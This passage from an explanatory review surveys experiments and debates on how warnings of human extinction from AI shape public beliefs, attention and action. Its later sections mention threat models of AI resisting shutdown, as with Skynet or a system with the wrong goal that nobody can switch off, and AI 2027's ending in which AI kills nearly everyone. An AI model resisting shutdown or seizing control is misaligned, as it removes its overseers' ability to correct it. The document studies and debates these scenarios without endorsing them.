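The person in the top row should care most about preventing anyone from building the system. The person in the bottom row thinks someone will build it anyway, so they should focus on making it safe. The asteroid comparison leaves out this difference, because nobody chooses whether an asteroid comes. The tiger cub and airliner comparisons capture it better, because someone chooses to keep the cub or board the plane.

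### Experiments on metaphors

No published experiment appears to have given different people different comparisons from this list and then measured how far they believed the warning or what policies they supported. Writing for Rethink Priorities in 2023, Moss recommended a similar test of whether messages about AI do better or worse when they mention other dangers. Researchers have mostly classified metaphors instead. Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies* (2025) describes several schemes for sorting them, including Maas's. *From tools to thieves* (2025) collected metaphors the public uses for AI, which can show how people see it but not whether a metaphor changed their minds.

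In the best-known experiment on metaphors and policy, a 2011 study that Maas describes, people who read about crime as a "beast" were more likely to recommend tougher law enforcement, while those who read about it as a "virus" put more emphasis on measures like those in public health. Most people in both groups still preferred law enforcement. Later attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success.

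For AI, the closest evidence is about wording that makes machines sound human. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, asked Americans for their views on AI before and after they read seven or eight pages of articles. One group read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while another read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Two more groups read texts with a similar difference in wording about recommendation systems, the software that suggests films or products. The four groups included 718 people.

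The researchers compared changes in 13 measures, including whether people feared losing control of AI and whom they blamed for harm. They used Bayes factors, which measure how much better the results fit one hypothesis than another. When they combined the results for both kinds of technology, the Bayes factors favoured the hypothesis that wording made no difference for 12 of the 13 measures and were inconclusive for the other. The wording could still have a small effect, or a larger one that builds up over months of reading the news.

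We can't learn much from these results about comparing AI with aliens or tigers. Hou and colleagues tried to change only the language and keep the content the same, which makes their study a test of equivalence framing. A speaker who compares AI with a tiger cub adds a claim about how AI will develop, so an experiment on that comparison would mostly test emphasis framing. Another 97 participants read articles that openly warned of catastrophe, one of which compared AI's potential power with that of nuclear weapons. Some of their views changed, but they all read the same articles, so the nuclear comparison may not have contributed to the change.

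## Do warnings of extinction change what people believe?

People who have just read or heard a warning usually rate extinction from AI as somewhat more likely than they did before. Researchers and campaigners have tested this repeatedly since late 2022, using articles, videos, headlines and a public lecture. The size of the change depends a lot on how they measured it, and the largest changes tend to come from the studies with the weakest designs.

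### Asking the same people twice

In December 2022 the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, recruited 500 Americans and Dutch people online for ten small surveys. Participants answered the same questions before and after reading one article or watching one video. The material included a CNN video about Stephen Hawking's fears, a short explainer from Vox and two pieces from the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. According to the group's *Paper Summary*, the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

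The participants also listed the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction. More than 90% left AI out at first. Afterwards, 26% to 64% of participants, depending on the group, ranked AI higher or mentioned it for the first time. This is weak evidence of a change in belief, because people who have just watched a video about AI will naturally think of AI when writing a list.

The Existential Risk Observatory ran a second study, *AI X-risk in the News*, in April 2023 with 350 Americans and seven media items. Average estimates rose by 4 to 11 points, depending on the item, and concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The largest rise in estimates followed an essay in *TIME* in which Yudkowsky argued for shutting down AI development. Only 50 people saw each item, so the ranking of the items could easily change if the study were repeated.

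Neither study had a control group of people who answered the questions twice without seeing a warning in between, so the Observatory couldn't separate the effect of the material from the effect of its own procedure. One likely problem is the demand effect, in which respondents give the answer they think the researcher wants. People who are asked again how likely AI is to end humanity, just after watching a video about how it could, can easily guess the purpose of the question.

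For *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson had a hundred Americans, 20 of them friends and family, read one of four short texts and say whether it had changed their concern about catastrophic risks. They could choose "less concerned", "no change" or one of three degrees of "more concerned". 79% said they were more concerned, and 2% said they were less concerned. Wilson concluded that public concern is very easy to influence, but the question made the study's purpose obvious, and three of the five possible answers favored that conclusion. Wilson also never asked participants how concerned they had been before reading.

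AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* asked about 500 Americans how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity, showed each of them one of eleven arguments, and asked again. After seeing the argument, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. The average rise was about 1.3 points.

One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, which claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Two of the real arguments did worse than the dummy at raising estimates, and participants rated the dummy the third most compelling. Either many participants were barely reading, or a page that introduces an argument about a threat to humanity has some effect whatever the argument says.

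The argument from expert opinion did worst. It cited expert estimates of the chance of extinction, such as 5%, and a reader of the results pointed out that this could lower people's answers. The average participant had started at 24%, so learning that experts say 5% is a good reason to go lower.

People changed their estimates more often when they entered them with a slider than with buttons or a text box, probably because it is hard to set a slider to the same spot twice. They also gave much lower estimates when they chose from buttons, two of which were "less than 1%" and "1–5%". Initial estimates from different studies are therefore a poor guide to whether one group is more worried than another.

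In an earlier round of about 40 people, AI Impacts printed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only seven raised them. The round was tiny, but it matters because most of the other studies showed people a warning and no reply. Outside a survey, people who read a warning from Hinton may well read a rebuttal from LeCun too.

### Experiments with a control group

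A randomised experiment deals with some of these problems by assigning people to groups by chance. If only one group reads a warning, a later difference between the groups is unlikely to come from who is in them or from the questions they were asked.

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna's master's dissertation at Oxford, describes an experiment that assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three articles explained that future AI might cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One was frightening, one stressed promising work on reducing the danger, and one moved from fear to hope. The frightening article raised people's assessment of the risk most. On a seven-point scale, 9% of its readers called the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who called it "extremely low" was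 a third of the control group's.

The study used only one article for each tone, so another difference between the texts could explain part of the result. Johanna also says that it tested too many things without firm hypotheses, which makes a chance finding more likely. Demand effects could have contributed too, but the shift at both ends of the scale is hard to attribute to the procedure alone.

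A larger experiment in May 2024 tested messages about AI's everyday effects rather than extinction. Researchers surveyed 3,165 Americans, some of whom read only a definition of AI, while others also read a mock news article of about 400 words on its benefits or its risks. The risk article lowered people's expectations of AI's effects on jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale, while the benefit article raised them by 0.40. The risk article also slightly raised support for federal regulation, by 0.21 points.

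This is good evidence that a single article can change people's attitudes to AI for a few minutes. It is weaker evidence about warnings of extinction, because the article covered topics such as surveillance and pupils who never learn to write. The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article to read, so its careless members were less likely to be removed, and the groups were no longer perfectly comparable.

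The length of a warning may affect how much it changes people's views. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021), an earlier American experiment, tested single sentences and pictures, including some of frightening AIs from films. Support for developing AI was 55% among people who read that it "could spell the end of humanity", along with other dangers, and 58% among those who read no such sentence.

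A control group that reads nothing does not remove the demand effect, because only the people who read a warning have a reason to guess what the researchers want. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a better design for two other dangers that feel remote, cuts to science funding and cyberattacks on satellites. Some participants spent about six minutes using an AI system to write a story about how the event would affect their own lives. A second group read an expert's story on the same general subject, and a third used the same system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity.

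Readers of the expert's story could guess the study's purpose about as easily as people who wrote their own, so guessing is unlikely to explain a difference between the two groups. The third group showed how much of the effect came from simply writing with an AI. In both experiments, people who wrote about themselves felt closer to the danger than those who read the expert's story, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. The average writer therefore felt closer to it than about 64% of the readers did. The writers' views on policy changed considerably in the satellite experiment (0.54 standard deviations) but only a little in the science funding experiment (0.16).

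The satellite result makes it reasonable to hope that a more personal story would also make people take the danger of an AI takeover more seriously. But the science funding result suggests that people can feel closer to a problem without changing their minds much about what to do. Nobody has yet published a test of warnings about extinction from AI with both kinds of control group.

### The distraction hypothesis

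Some critics fear that warnings of extinction could work, and so draw attention away from harms AI already does, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. This is called the distraction hypothesis, and many people argued for it in 2023, after the open letter calling for a pause and the CAIS statement. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, said that a "fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" was hijacking the debate about regulation. *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes a *Nature* editorial that asked people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. In *Scientific American*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender wanted policy to rest on relevant research and complained that too much AI research came from companies or industry-funded academics.

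These critics made two claims that need different evidence. One is that members of the public who hear warnings of extinction will care less about present harms. The other is that journalists, funders and politicians will give those harms less space, money and time. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, made the second claim when she warned about "the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

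Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the first claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They preregistered the experiments, publishing their hypotheses and methods in advance. The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

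Hoes and Gilardi showed participants five headlines, each with a short opening text, about either AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits. A control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines from real ones in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were in the next ten years, and how much they would matter.

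The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines on these ratings. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses (they had preregistered 69), and a dash means there is no figure.

| Rating | Scale | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
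| AI can cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI can cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI can cause present harms | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Present harms are likely | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Present harms would matter | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The extinction headlines made people more inclined to think that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The average answer rose by 0.28 on the five-point scale, the same as if 28 out of every 100 people had moved up one step and the rest had not moved. The effect was weaker on the ten-point scale, where the rise of 0.31 is a much smaller part of the range.

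Most of the other rows show small rises, where we would expect falls if extinction headlines distracted people. In the first experiment, the headlines also significantly increased the belief that AI could cause present harms. Participants in every group still thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter somewhat less. After the correction, this result narrowly missed significance (the adjusted P-value was 0.051, just above the usual limit of 0.05). The third experiment, which had more participants, found no such fall. Its margin of error was roughly 0.3 points either way, so a real fall of 0.42 among its participants is unlikely. But half the participants in the second experiment were British and none in the third were, so the third could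 not show whether Britons react differently.

The wording of the first question also makes the main result harder to interpret. Participants rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem, so a higher rating doesn't show whether the headlines changed their view of what is possible or of what is likely. Hoes and Gilardi recognised this ambiguity and added separate questions about likelihood and impact in the later experiments.

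Supporters of the warnings have sometimes read too much into the result. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes from it that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes said more carefully, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that the long-term discussion does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, also treats the experiments as evidence about individuals and leaves open what happens to funding and regulators' attention.

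A survey respondent can rate two dangers highly, but a parliamentary committee has limited time, and an afternoon it spends on superintelligence can't be spent on biased hiring software. The second claim therefore needs evidence about institutions, and the available evidence is old and sparse.

*Attention on existential risk from AI*, written in late 2023 by someone who works in AI governance, collected some of the evidence on whether warnings of extinction draw attention away from AI's present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, although talk of extinction had been widespread that spring. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, up from $570,000 over five years in 2021. Google searches for most present harms and for the people who campaign against them held steady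 or rose. Copyright was a possible exception, since people searched for it less when interest in extinction was high, after adjusting for general interest in AI.

The British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 fits the distraction hypothesis better. Three of its four roundtables on risks related to extinction, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms. They may well be right, but a government that had been distracted from those harms would give the same explanation.

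None of this shows what would have happened without the warnings. ChatGPT increased interest in every kind of AI risk, so attention to present harms could have grown even if the warnings reduced it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) makes the same point against those critics who argue that talk of extinction creates hype and investment, since ChatGPT could have caused both the talk and the investment.

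### Newcomers and experts

In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed the arguments with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35, and took questions for another 13. Kestin raised counterarguments, such as that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares what 89 audience members thought before and after the event.

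The median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. People chose from seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each, so the median rose 20 points by moving from "40–60%" to the next range up. The mean rose by about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it.

The less people said they had known about the subject, the more often they raised their estimate:

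| Knew about the argument before | People | Raised estimate | Unchanged | Lowered estimate | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

(One more person had known nothing at all.) Nine of the 15 newcomers' answers rose and none fell. Newcomers might have had vaguer opinions, and so less stable answers, but that wouldn't explain this pattern because unstable answers should fall as often as they rise.

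A demand effect could produce that pattern, especially if people without a firm opinion are more willing to go along with the speaker. Respondents answered anonymously, which reduces the pressure to agree but doesn't remove it. Kestin and Soares also waited until after the event to ask people how much they had known before it, so anyone the talk surprised might have remembered knowing less than they did.

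Sceptics are most likely to quote the result for experts, which rests on two people who lowered their estimates. None of the ten experts raised theirs, compared with 22% of the people who knew "a great deal". If experts were really just as likely to raise their estimates, the chance that none of ten would do so is about 8% (0.78¹⁰), which is low but doesn't rule out luck. The experts had also classified themselves as experts.

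The audience was unusual. They had chosen to attend a talk about human extinction, and 93% of the 89 already agreed with the CAIS statement before it began (96% did afterwards). Their average estimate of 50.5% was about three times that of the AI researchers in the 2023 survey, although they were asked to assume that companies would develop AI "largely unimpeded". About 180 people attended, 129 answered the first survey and 113 the second. Kestin and Soares could match only 89 people across both, so if unconvinced listeners left early, the figures overstate the talk's effect. Soares also both gave the talk and co-wrote the study, which is another reason for someone else to repeat it.

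Ashkinaze and colleagues found a similar difference in experiments that did have control groups. Among people who knew little about science funding, writing a personal story made the problem feel 0.55 standard deviations closer than reading the expert's story did. Among those who knew more, the difference was only 0.16. The pattern was similar for satellites, though less certain. Warnings of many kinds therefore probably have more effect on people who haven't heard them before.

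AI specialists' opinions shifted only slightly after they read warnings about AI, and the result was inconclusive. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 researchers, engineers and graduate students before and after they read one of four texts. Three were warnings, including one by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. With fewer than 30 people for each text, Field could have detected only a large change.

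Most of these specialists (63%) had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, although it is one of the main steps in the case for concern. The least worried participants knew least about such ideas. Field suggests that teaching the concepts would help to communicate the risk, but the correlation can't establish this, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. About 90% of the people Field contacted didn't reply.

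### Did the message seem credible?

A warning can change someone's estimate of the risk even if they don't find it very credible. Johanna measured both and found that readers of the frightening article raised their estimates most, but rated it less credible than readers of the hopeful article rated theirs. Johanna's analysis suggests that fear raised their estimates while doubts about the article limited the increase. This is only a plausible reading, because the articles were randomly assigned but people's fear and scepticism were not.

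Most other researchers either measured something close to credibility or ignored it. AI Impacts asked how "compelling" each argument was, but the music argument's good score makes those answers difficult to trust. The Existential Risk Observatory asked whether people trusted the outlet. More than 80% had some trust in *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN and *TIME*, compared with about 58% for Fox News, and items from the more trusted outlets were better at getting people to list AI as a cause of extinction. But each outlet's material was different, so more persuasive articles could explain the result equally well.

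Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes tests from the summer of 2026 in which conservatives and liberals turned a dial up or down as they listened to a script. In the second round, the script included the Hugging Face break-in. The testers concluded, to their surprise, that people needed a real example of harm before catastrophic risks seemed plausible.

Participants in the same round also mentioned *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *I, Robot* and several episodes of *Star Trek*. People could evidently think of films and still find the danger more plausible, which counts against the simple view that a resemblance to fiction makes them dismiss it. But the testers had changed two things at once. The new script described the incident and admitted that the risk sounded like Hollywood, and Engagious thinks the admission may have brought the films to mind. A proper experiment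 would give some people the incident, others the admission, others both, and the rest neither.

### How long does the change last?

None of the researchers who tested warnings of extinction appears to have surveyed the same people again weeks later. The Harvard audience answered the second survey the same evening. The Existential Risk Observatory said it hadn't studied how long the effect lasted, but cited earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted.

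More recent evidence on persuasion is less encouraging. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people discussed political issues with either an AI system or a skilled human persuader. When researchers contacted them again in September 2026, about 14% of the AI's original effect remained, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

A decline of that size would reduce the 6.8-point rise in the Observatory's first study to about one point, compared with 3.4 points if half the effect lasted. To detect a lasting one-point rise reliably, researchers would need nearly 10,000 people in each group if people's estimates typically differ from the average by 25 points, which is a guess. They would need fewer if they also used each person's earlier answer. The Harvard study had 89 people and no control group.

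However, these studies tested a single exposure, while real audiences hear the warning many times, from different people and alongside news about AI. Repetition could have an effect that one article can't, or people could get used to the warning and stop listening. An experiment would have to run for months to find out which happens.

Such an experiment would also be harder to run now. In December 2022 the Observatory could show a warning to people, most of whom had never thought of AI as a possible cause of extinction. By September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) was describing extinction as part of the mainstream conversation. Fewer people are new to the idea, so one more article would probably change fewer minds than it did then, and members of a control group may already have seen a similar one.

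## Which ways of putting the risk lead people to act?

A person can come to believe that extinction from AI is more likely than they thought and still do nothing about it. Campaigners want people to sign petitions, write to their representatives and vote differently, but they disagree about how to persuade them. Some say outright that everyone will die. Others keep to a sober tone, tell stories, or talk mainly about jobs and children and say little about extinction.

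No published experiment appears to have compared all four approaches and measured what people did afterwards. The evidence comes from health campaigns, one experiment on attitudes to weapons, one large message test and the campaigners' experience.

### Fear and a way to respond

A campaigner who says AI could kill everyone is making what psychologists call a fear appeal, a message that describes a danger in order to get people to follow its advice. Researchers have tested fear appeals for more than 60 years, mostly on health topics such as smoking and vaccination.

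According to one of the main theories, the extended parallel process model, people who hear about a threat ask themselves whether they can do anything about it. The answer depends on whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy). If both seem likely, they deal with the danger, for example by getting vaccinated. If not, they deal with their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, playing down the danger or rejecting the message, as *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* explains. On this theory, someone who sees no way to stop superhuman AI may cope with their fear by dismissing the warning as science fiction.

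Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, tested this theory and several others by combining the results of experiments on 27,372 people in 248 samples. They measured how much more a frightening message moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction than a less frightening message or no message did.

| Fear appeals | Average effect (standard deviations) | 95% interval |
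|---|---|---|
| All | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 |
| With a statement that people can respond effectively | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 |
| Without such a statement | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| Recommending a one-off action | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| Recommending a repeated action | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 |
| High fear compared with moderate fear | −0.05 | −0.34 to 0.24 |

An effect of 0.29 means that the average person who saw the frightening message moved further than about 61% of the comparison group. Messages that included a workable response had about twice the effect of those that didn't. In a 2009 experiment from the collection, by Wong and Cappella, the threat had no effect when the message lacked such a response (−0.01) and a large effect when the message included one (0.81).

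On average, though, messages that presented a threat without a response still helped a little. Tannenbaum and colleagues therefore rejected the stronger version of the theory, in which such messages backfire, and found no other circumstances in which fear appeals reliably did harm. However, *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a long dispute in which opponents argue that frightening messages trigger defensive reactions and work only in rare cases.

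Two other results matter for warnings about AI. Raising fear from moderate to high made no detectable difference, though only 21 samples allowed this comparison and the interval is wide. A campaigner may therefore gain little by making a frightening message more frightening, but may not lose much either. Messages that mentioned death also did not fail in the ways terror management theory predicts, which is another reason to doubt that people reject warnings about AI because they are reminded of dying.

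Most of these experiments measured the outcome within a day, and more than half used university students. There is less evidence on what people do than on what they say they will do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, reports that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of those articles measured behaviour, and it found that adding a fear appeal to a flipchart made no difference to how many people got vaccinated against tetanus.

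Frightening messages don't always change intentions. *Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?* found that people who read a more threatening article about the disease were no more willing to follow the rules than people who read a milder one. The more threatening article made readers feel only slightly more threatened, so this was a weak test. It was still realistic, because most people had already heard a great deal about COVID by then, as many now have about AI.

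An email to a politician about superhuman AI protects nobody unless thousands of others write too, the politician acts, and other countries do the same, whereas a vaccine protects the person who gets it even if nobody else gets one. Campaigners can make the email easy to send, but showing that it would work is much harder. Ministers and senators have more power to respond, so a frightening message might move them more than it moves voters, though nobody seems to have tested this.

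### Saying it bluntly

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, wants major governments to shut down development of the most advanced AI worldwide. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) gave three reasons for saying so plainly. The first is that many other organisations already take a diplomatic line, even though many of their staff privately agree with MIRI. The second is that audiences are tired of ordinary politics and know when someone is manipulating them. The third is that politicians will pass strong enough laws only if they understand that superhuman AI with the wrong goals would kill everyone, including their own children.

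The third reason depends on how much good a partial measure would do. MIRI believes nothing less than a worldwide halt will prevent extinction, and expects the usual bargaining to weaken any milder proposal until it is useless. If that is right, a diplomatic campaign that wins a reporting requirement achieves almost nothing. Someone who thinks reporting requirements, safety tests and better security would each reduce the risk has much less reason to refuse a compromise.

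MIRI accepts that officials may ignore its staff or stop inviting them in the short term. It also makes a request it calls less dramatic, that governments and AI companies prepare an "off-switch", the agreements and controls they would need if they later decided to stop. This is more feasible than an immediate halt and close to what the AI companies' employees asked for in July 2026.

Soares defends the approach in the 2025 MIRI post *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He argues that listeners pick up on a speaker's embarrassment, so a person who treats the belief as shameful teaches others to do the same. He describes a dinner where he urged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest thing they said was that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence was a much bigger worry and could start to wipe out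 humanity in as little as three years.

Soares's main evidence is the praise that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* received before publication. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time, which is a good result for a book with that title. Soares also reports that few of the famous people they wrote to without an introduction answered, and that most people who work in AI declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book privately, but none would yet do so in public.

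Praising a book risks much less than voting for a ban, and an endorser may think only that people should discuss the subject. The members of Congress are the most informative case because they had something to lose. Apparently, the blunt message had persuaded some of them that the danger was serious, but they still didn't think it was safe to say so.

Soares and a friend drew opposite lessons from SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The friend, who had helped write it, thought a slightly milder bill might have become law. Soares thought politicians saw SB 1047 as an ordinary attempt to regulate a new industry because it contained too little about extinction. He thinks people find it "fishy" when someone who expects everyone to die asks for annual reports. He admits that the bill's failure fits both explanations.

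*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* entered the *New York Times* best-seller lists, according to Wikipedia's article on the book, but its reviews were mixed. Stephen Marche, in the same newspaper, compared it to a Scientology manual, while *The New Yorker* listed it among the best books of the year. Several reviewers criticised the argument rather than the tone. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found it more accessible than the pair's earlier writing but less coherent, with examples that don't quite make sense. Kraus's (2025) main objection is the title of his review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

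Other reviewers struggled with how the message sounded. Lawson (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a review for family doctors, stated the message but admitted that it "almost brings a blush" to write it down because it seems so melodramatic. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalled that Yudkowsky had once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but added that a person can be overconfident and a serial doom-monger and still be right. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* set tone aside, arguing that only the truth of such a claim matters.

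These reactions suggest that a blunt message can embarrass or irritate people without stopping them from passing it on. They are weak evidence about the wider public, because reviewers are paid to read the whole book and give an opinion of it.

The main objection to bluntness is that it makes the case depend on certainty. A reader who thinks the risk is 5% could support strong precautions but may reject a book that predicts death for everyone. Mowshowitz's *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies* reprints a comment by Richard Korzekwa, who helped to launch the book, calling its title "pretty intense" and saying it conveyed a lot of confidence. Soares partly anticipates this problem. He uses "courage" to mean stating the full danger, and he accepts that an arrogant or overconfident manner can cause a backlash. On that view, a speaker could say that AI may kill everyone and still sound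 modest.

### Keeping it sober

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted to avoid "sci-fi" baggage in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He thought the style of enthusiasts who talk about uploaded minds and space travel made people take their underlying claims less seriously. The essay is about the benefits of AI, but the same reasoning applies to warnings.

*The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, criticises "doomerism", a term it uses for both the belief that doom is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about the risk. It argues that some of the least sensible people became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, using language that reminded listeners of religion or science fiction and demanding extreme measures without enough evidence. The essay argues that this provoked a backlash, after which politicians paid more attention to AI's opportunities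 than to its dangers. It recommends sticking to facts, admitting uncertainty and keeping government intervention as limited as possible.

Amodei does use science fiction in the same essay, which opens with a scene from the film *Contact*. In it, an astronomer says she would ask aliens how they survived their "technological adolescence" without destroying themselves. He uses the film to introduce a question and then argues without it, which seems different from asking readers to imagine themselves in the film.

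The best evidence for sober language is that it attracts people who would refuse to sign anything stronger, as the open letter of 2015 and the employees' letter of July 2026 did. Readers in Johanna's experiment also found a hopeful article more credible but less alarming than a frightening one, though a hopeful article is not quite the same as a sober one.

It is much harder to show that religious or fictional language caused the political backlash, because the United States also changed presidents, competition with China became a more common argument, and the industry spent more on politics. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the recent direction of American policy to the technology lobby and the Trump administration's outlook. If they are right, calmer language would not have prevented it.

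Critics of the sober approach say that mild language makes the danger sound mild. If someone calmly explains that the chance of catastrophe is one in six and then proposes a transparency law, the audience may think everything is under control. Soares objected to the employees' letter for a similar reason.

Research on fear appeals helps explain why neither side can easily win this argument. People respond best to a threat when the solution seems both achievable and sufficient. Amodei's limited rules are achievable but may not seem enough to prevent extinction. MIRI's worldwide halt would seem enough, but many listeners will doubt that governments could agree on it.

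### Telling stories

*AI 2027*, the scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues, follows a fictional American company and a Chinese rival as AI speeds up AI research. It has two endings. In one, the companies keep racing and their AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, people slow down in time to keep some control. A story like this shows readers how a catastrophe could happen, which a one-sentence statement can't do. The second ending also gives them a response to hope for.

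MIRI notes that JD Vance, the US vice president, had read the scenario shortly before an interviewer asked him whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. Soares was encouraged that Vance was discussing the real problem, but some of Soares's friends thought Vance sounded determined to race. The story may have helped get Vance thinking about loss of control, but it evidently did not persuade him to support a pause.

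A warning told as a story needs details, and a reader who finds one step implausible may reject the whole warning. The year in the title of *AI 2027* adds another problem, because critics can call the scenario a failed prediction if 2027 passes uneventfully, even though the paper presents it as one possible future.

The Future of Life Institute's 2017 short film *Slaughterbots* shows tiny drones that recognise people's faces and kill them. It ends with Stuart Russell asking viewers to help stop such weapons. The film presents a clear threat and a specific response, an international ban. It had millions of views, but that doesn't show how many viewers acted. The drones obey whoever releases them, so the film is about misuse rather than loss of control.

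The campaign that the film supported was a good case for studying whether science fiction affects people's views of policy. Campaigners called autonomous weapons "killer robots", and their opponents accused them of using films to scare the public. In 2018, the political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young published an experiment with a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, which they summarised for Good Authority, a politics site. They asked people what they thought of autonomous weapons and which popular films and series they had seen from a list that included several about killer robots. Half answered the film questions first, so they had science fiction in mind when they reached the weapons questions.

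Neither reminding people of the films nor calling the weapons "killer robots" made a significant difference overall. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they had answered the film questions first. But this happened only among the keenest fans. Few people mentioned science fiction when they explained their opposition in their own words.

With about 500 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect. For a view that about half the public holds, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be roughly six percentage points. Heavy viewers may also differ from other people in ways unrelated to films. Still, the result is evidence against both campaigners' hope and critics' fear that a film image will frighten the public.

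A phrase from science fiction, such as "killer robots", could help campaigners reach more people without changing what those people think. Carpenter had found earlier that support for a ban stayed the same whether the survey named the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" or described a campaign against fully autonomous weapons, but that the phrase seemed to affect media coverage.

### Whether to disown *The Terminator*

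Many people who warn about AI try to distance their warnings from the *Terminator* films. They explain that they are not worried about humanoid robots, machines that hate people, or a war that people could win. This corrects some misunderstandings and shows journalists that the subject is serious.

The 2022 forum post *AI Risk is like Terminator; Stop Saying it's Not* argued for admitting the resemblance. In the second *Terminator* film, the computer system Skynet attacks humanity after its operators panic and try to switch it off. This is fairly close to the argument that a capable system with the wrong goal would resist people who tried to stop it. A speaker who denies that the danger resembles *The Terminator* and then describes a machine that nobody can switch off may sound evasive.

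The evidence doesn't favour either side by much. Carpenter and Young's experiment suggests that just reminding most people of a film has little effect on their views, although it concerned weapons that governments were already developing. Engagious's 2026 message test doesn't settle the question, because its script combined the admission with the Hugging Face break-in.

If admitting that a warning resembles a science fiction film makes little difference to persuasion, accuracy is a good reason to admit the part of the likeness that is real. A speaker can agree that both involve a machine that people can't stop, then explain how they differ. The listener has probably thought of the film anyway, and this answer moves the conversation on to whether people could lose control of AI.

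### Talking about jobs and children

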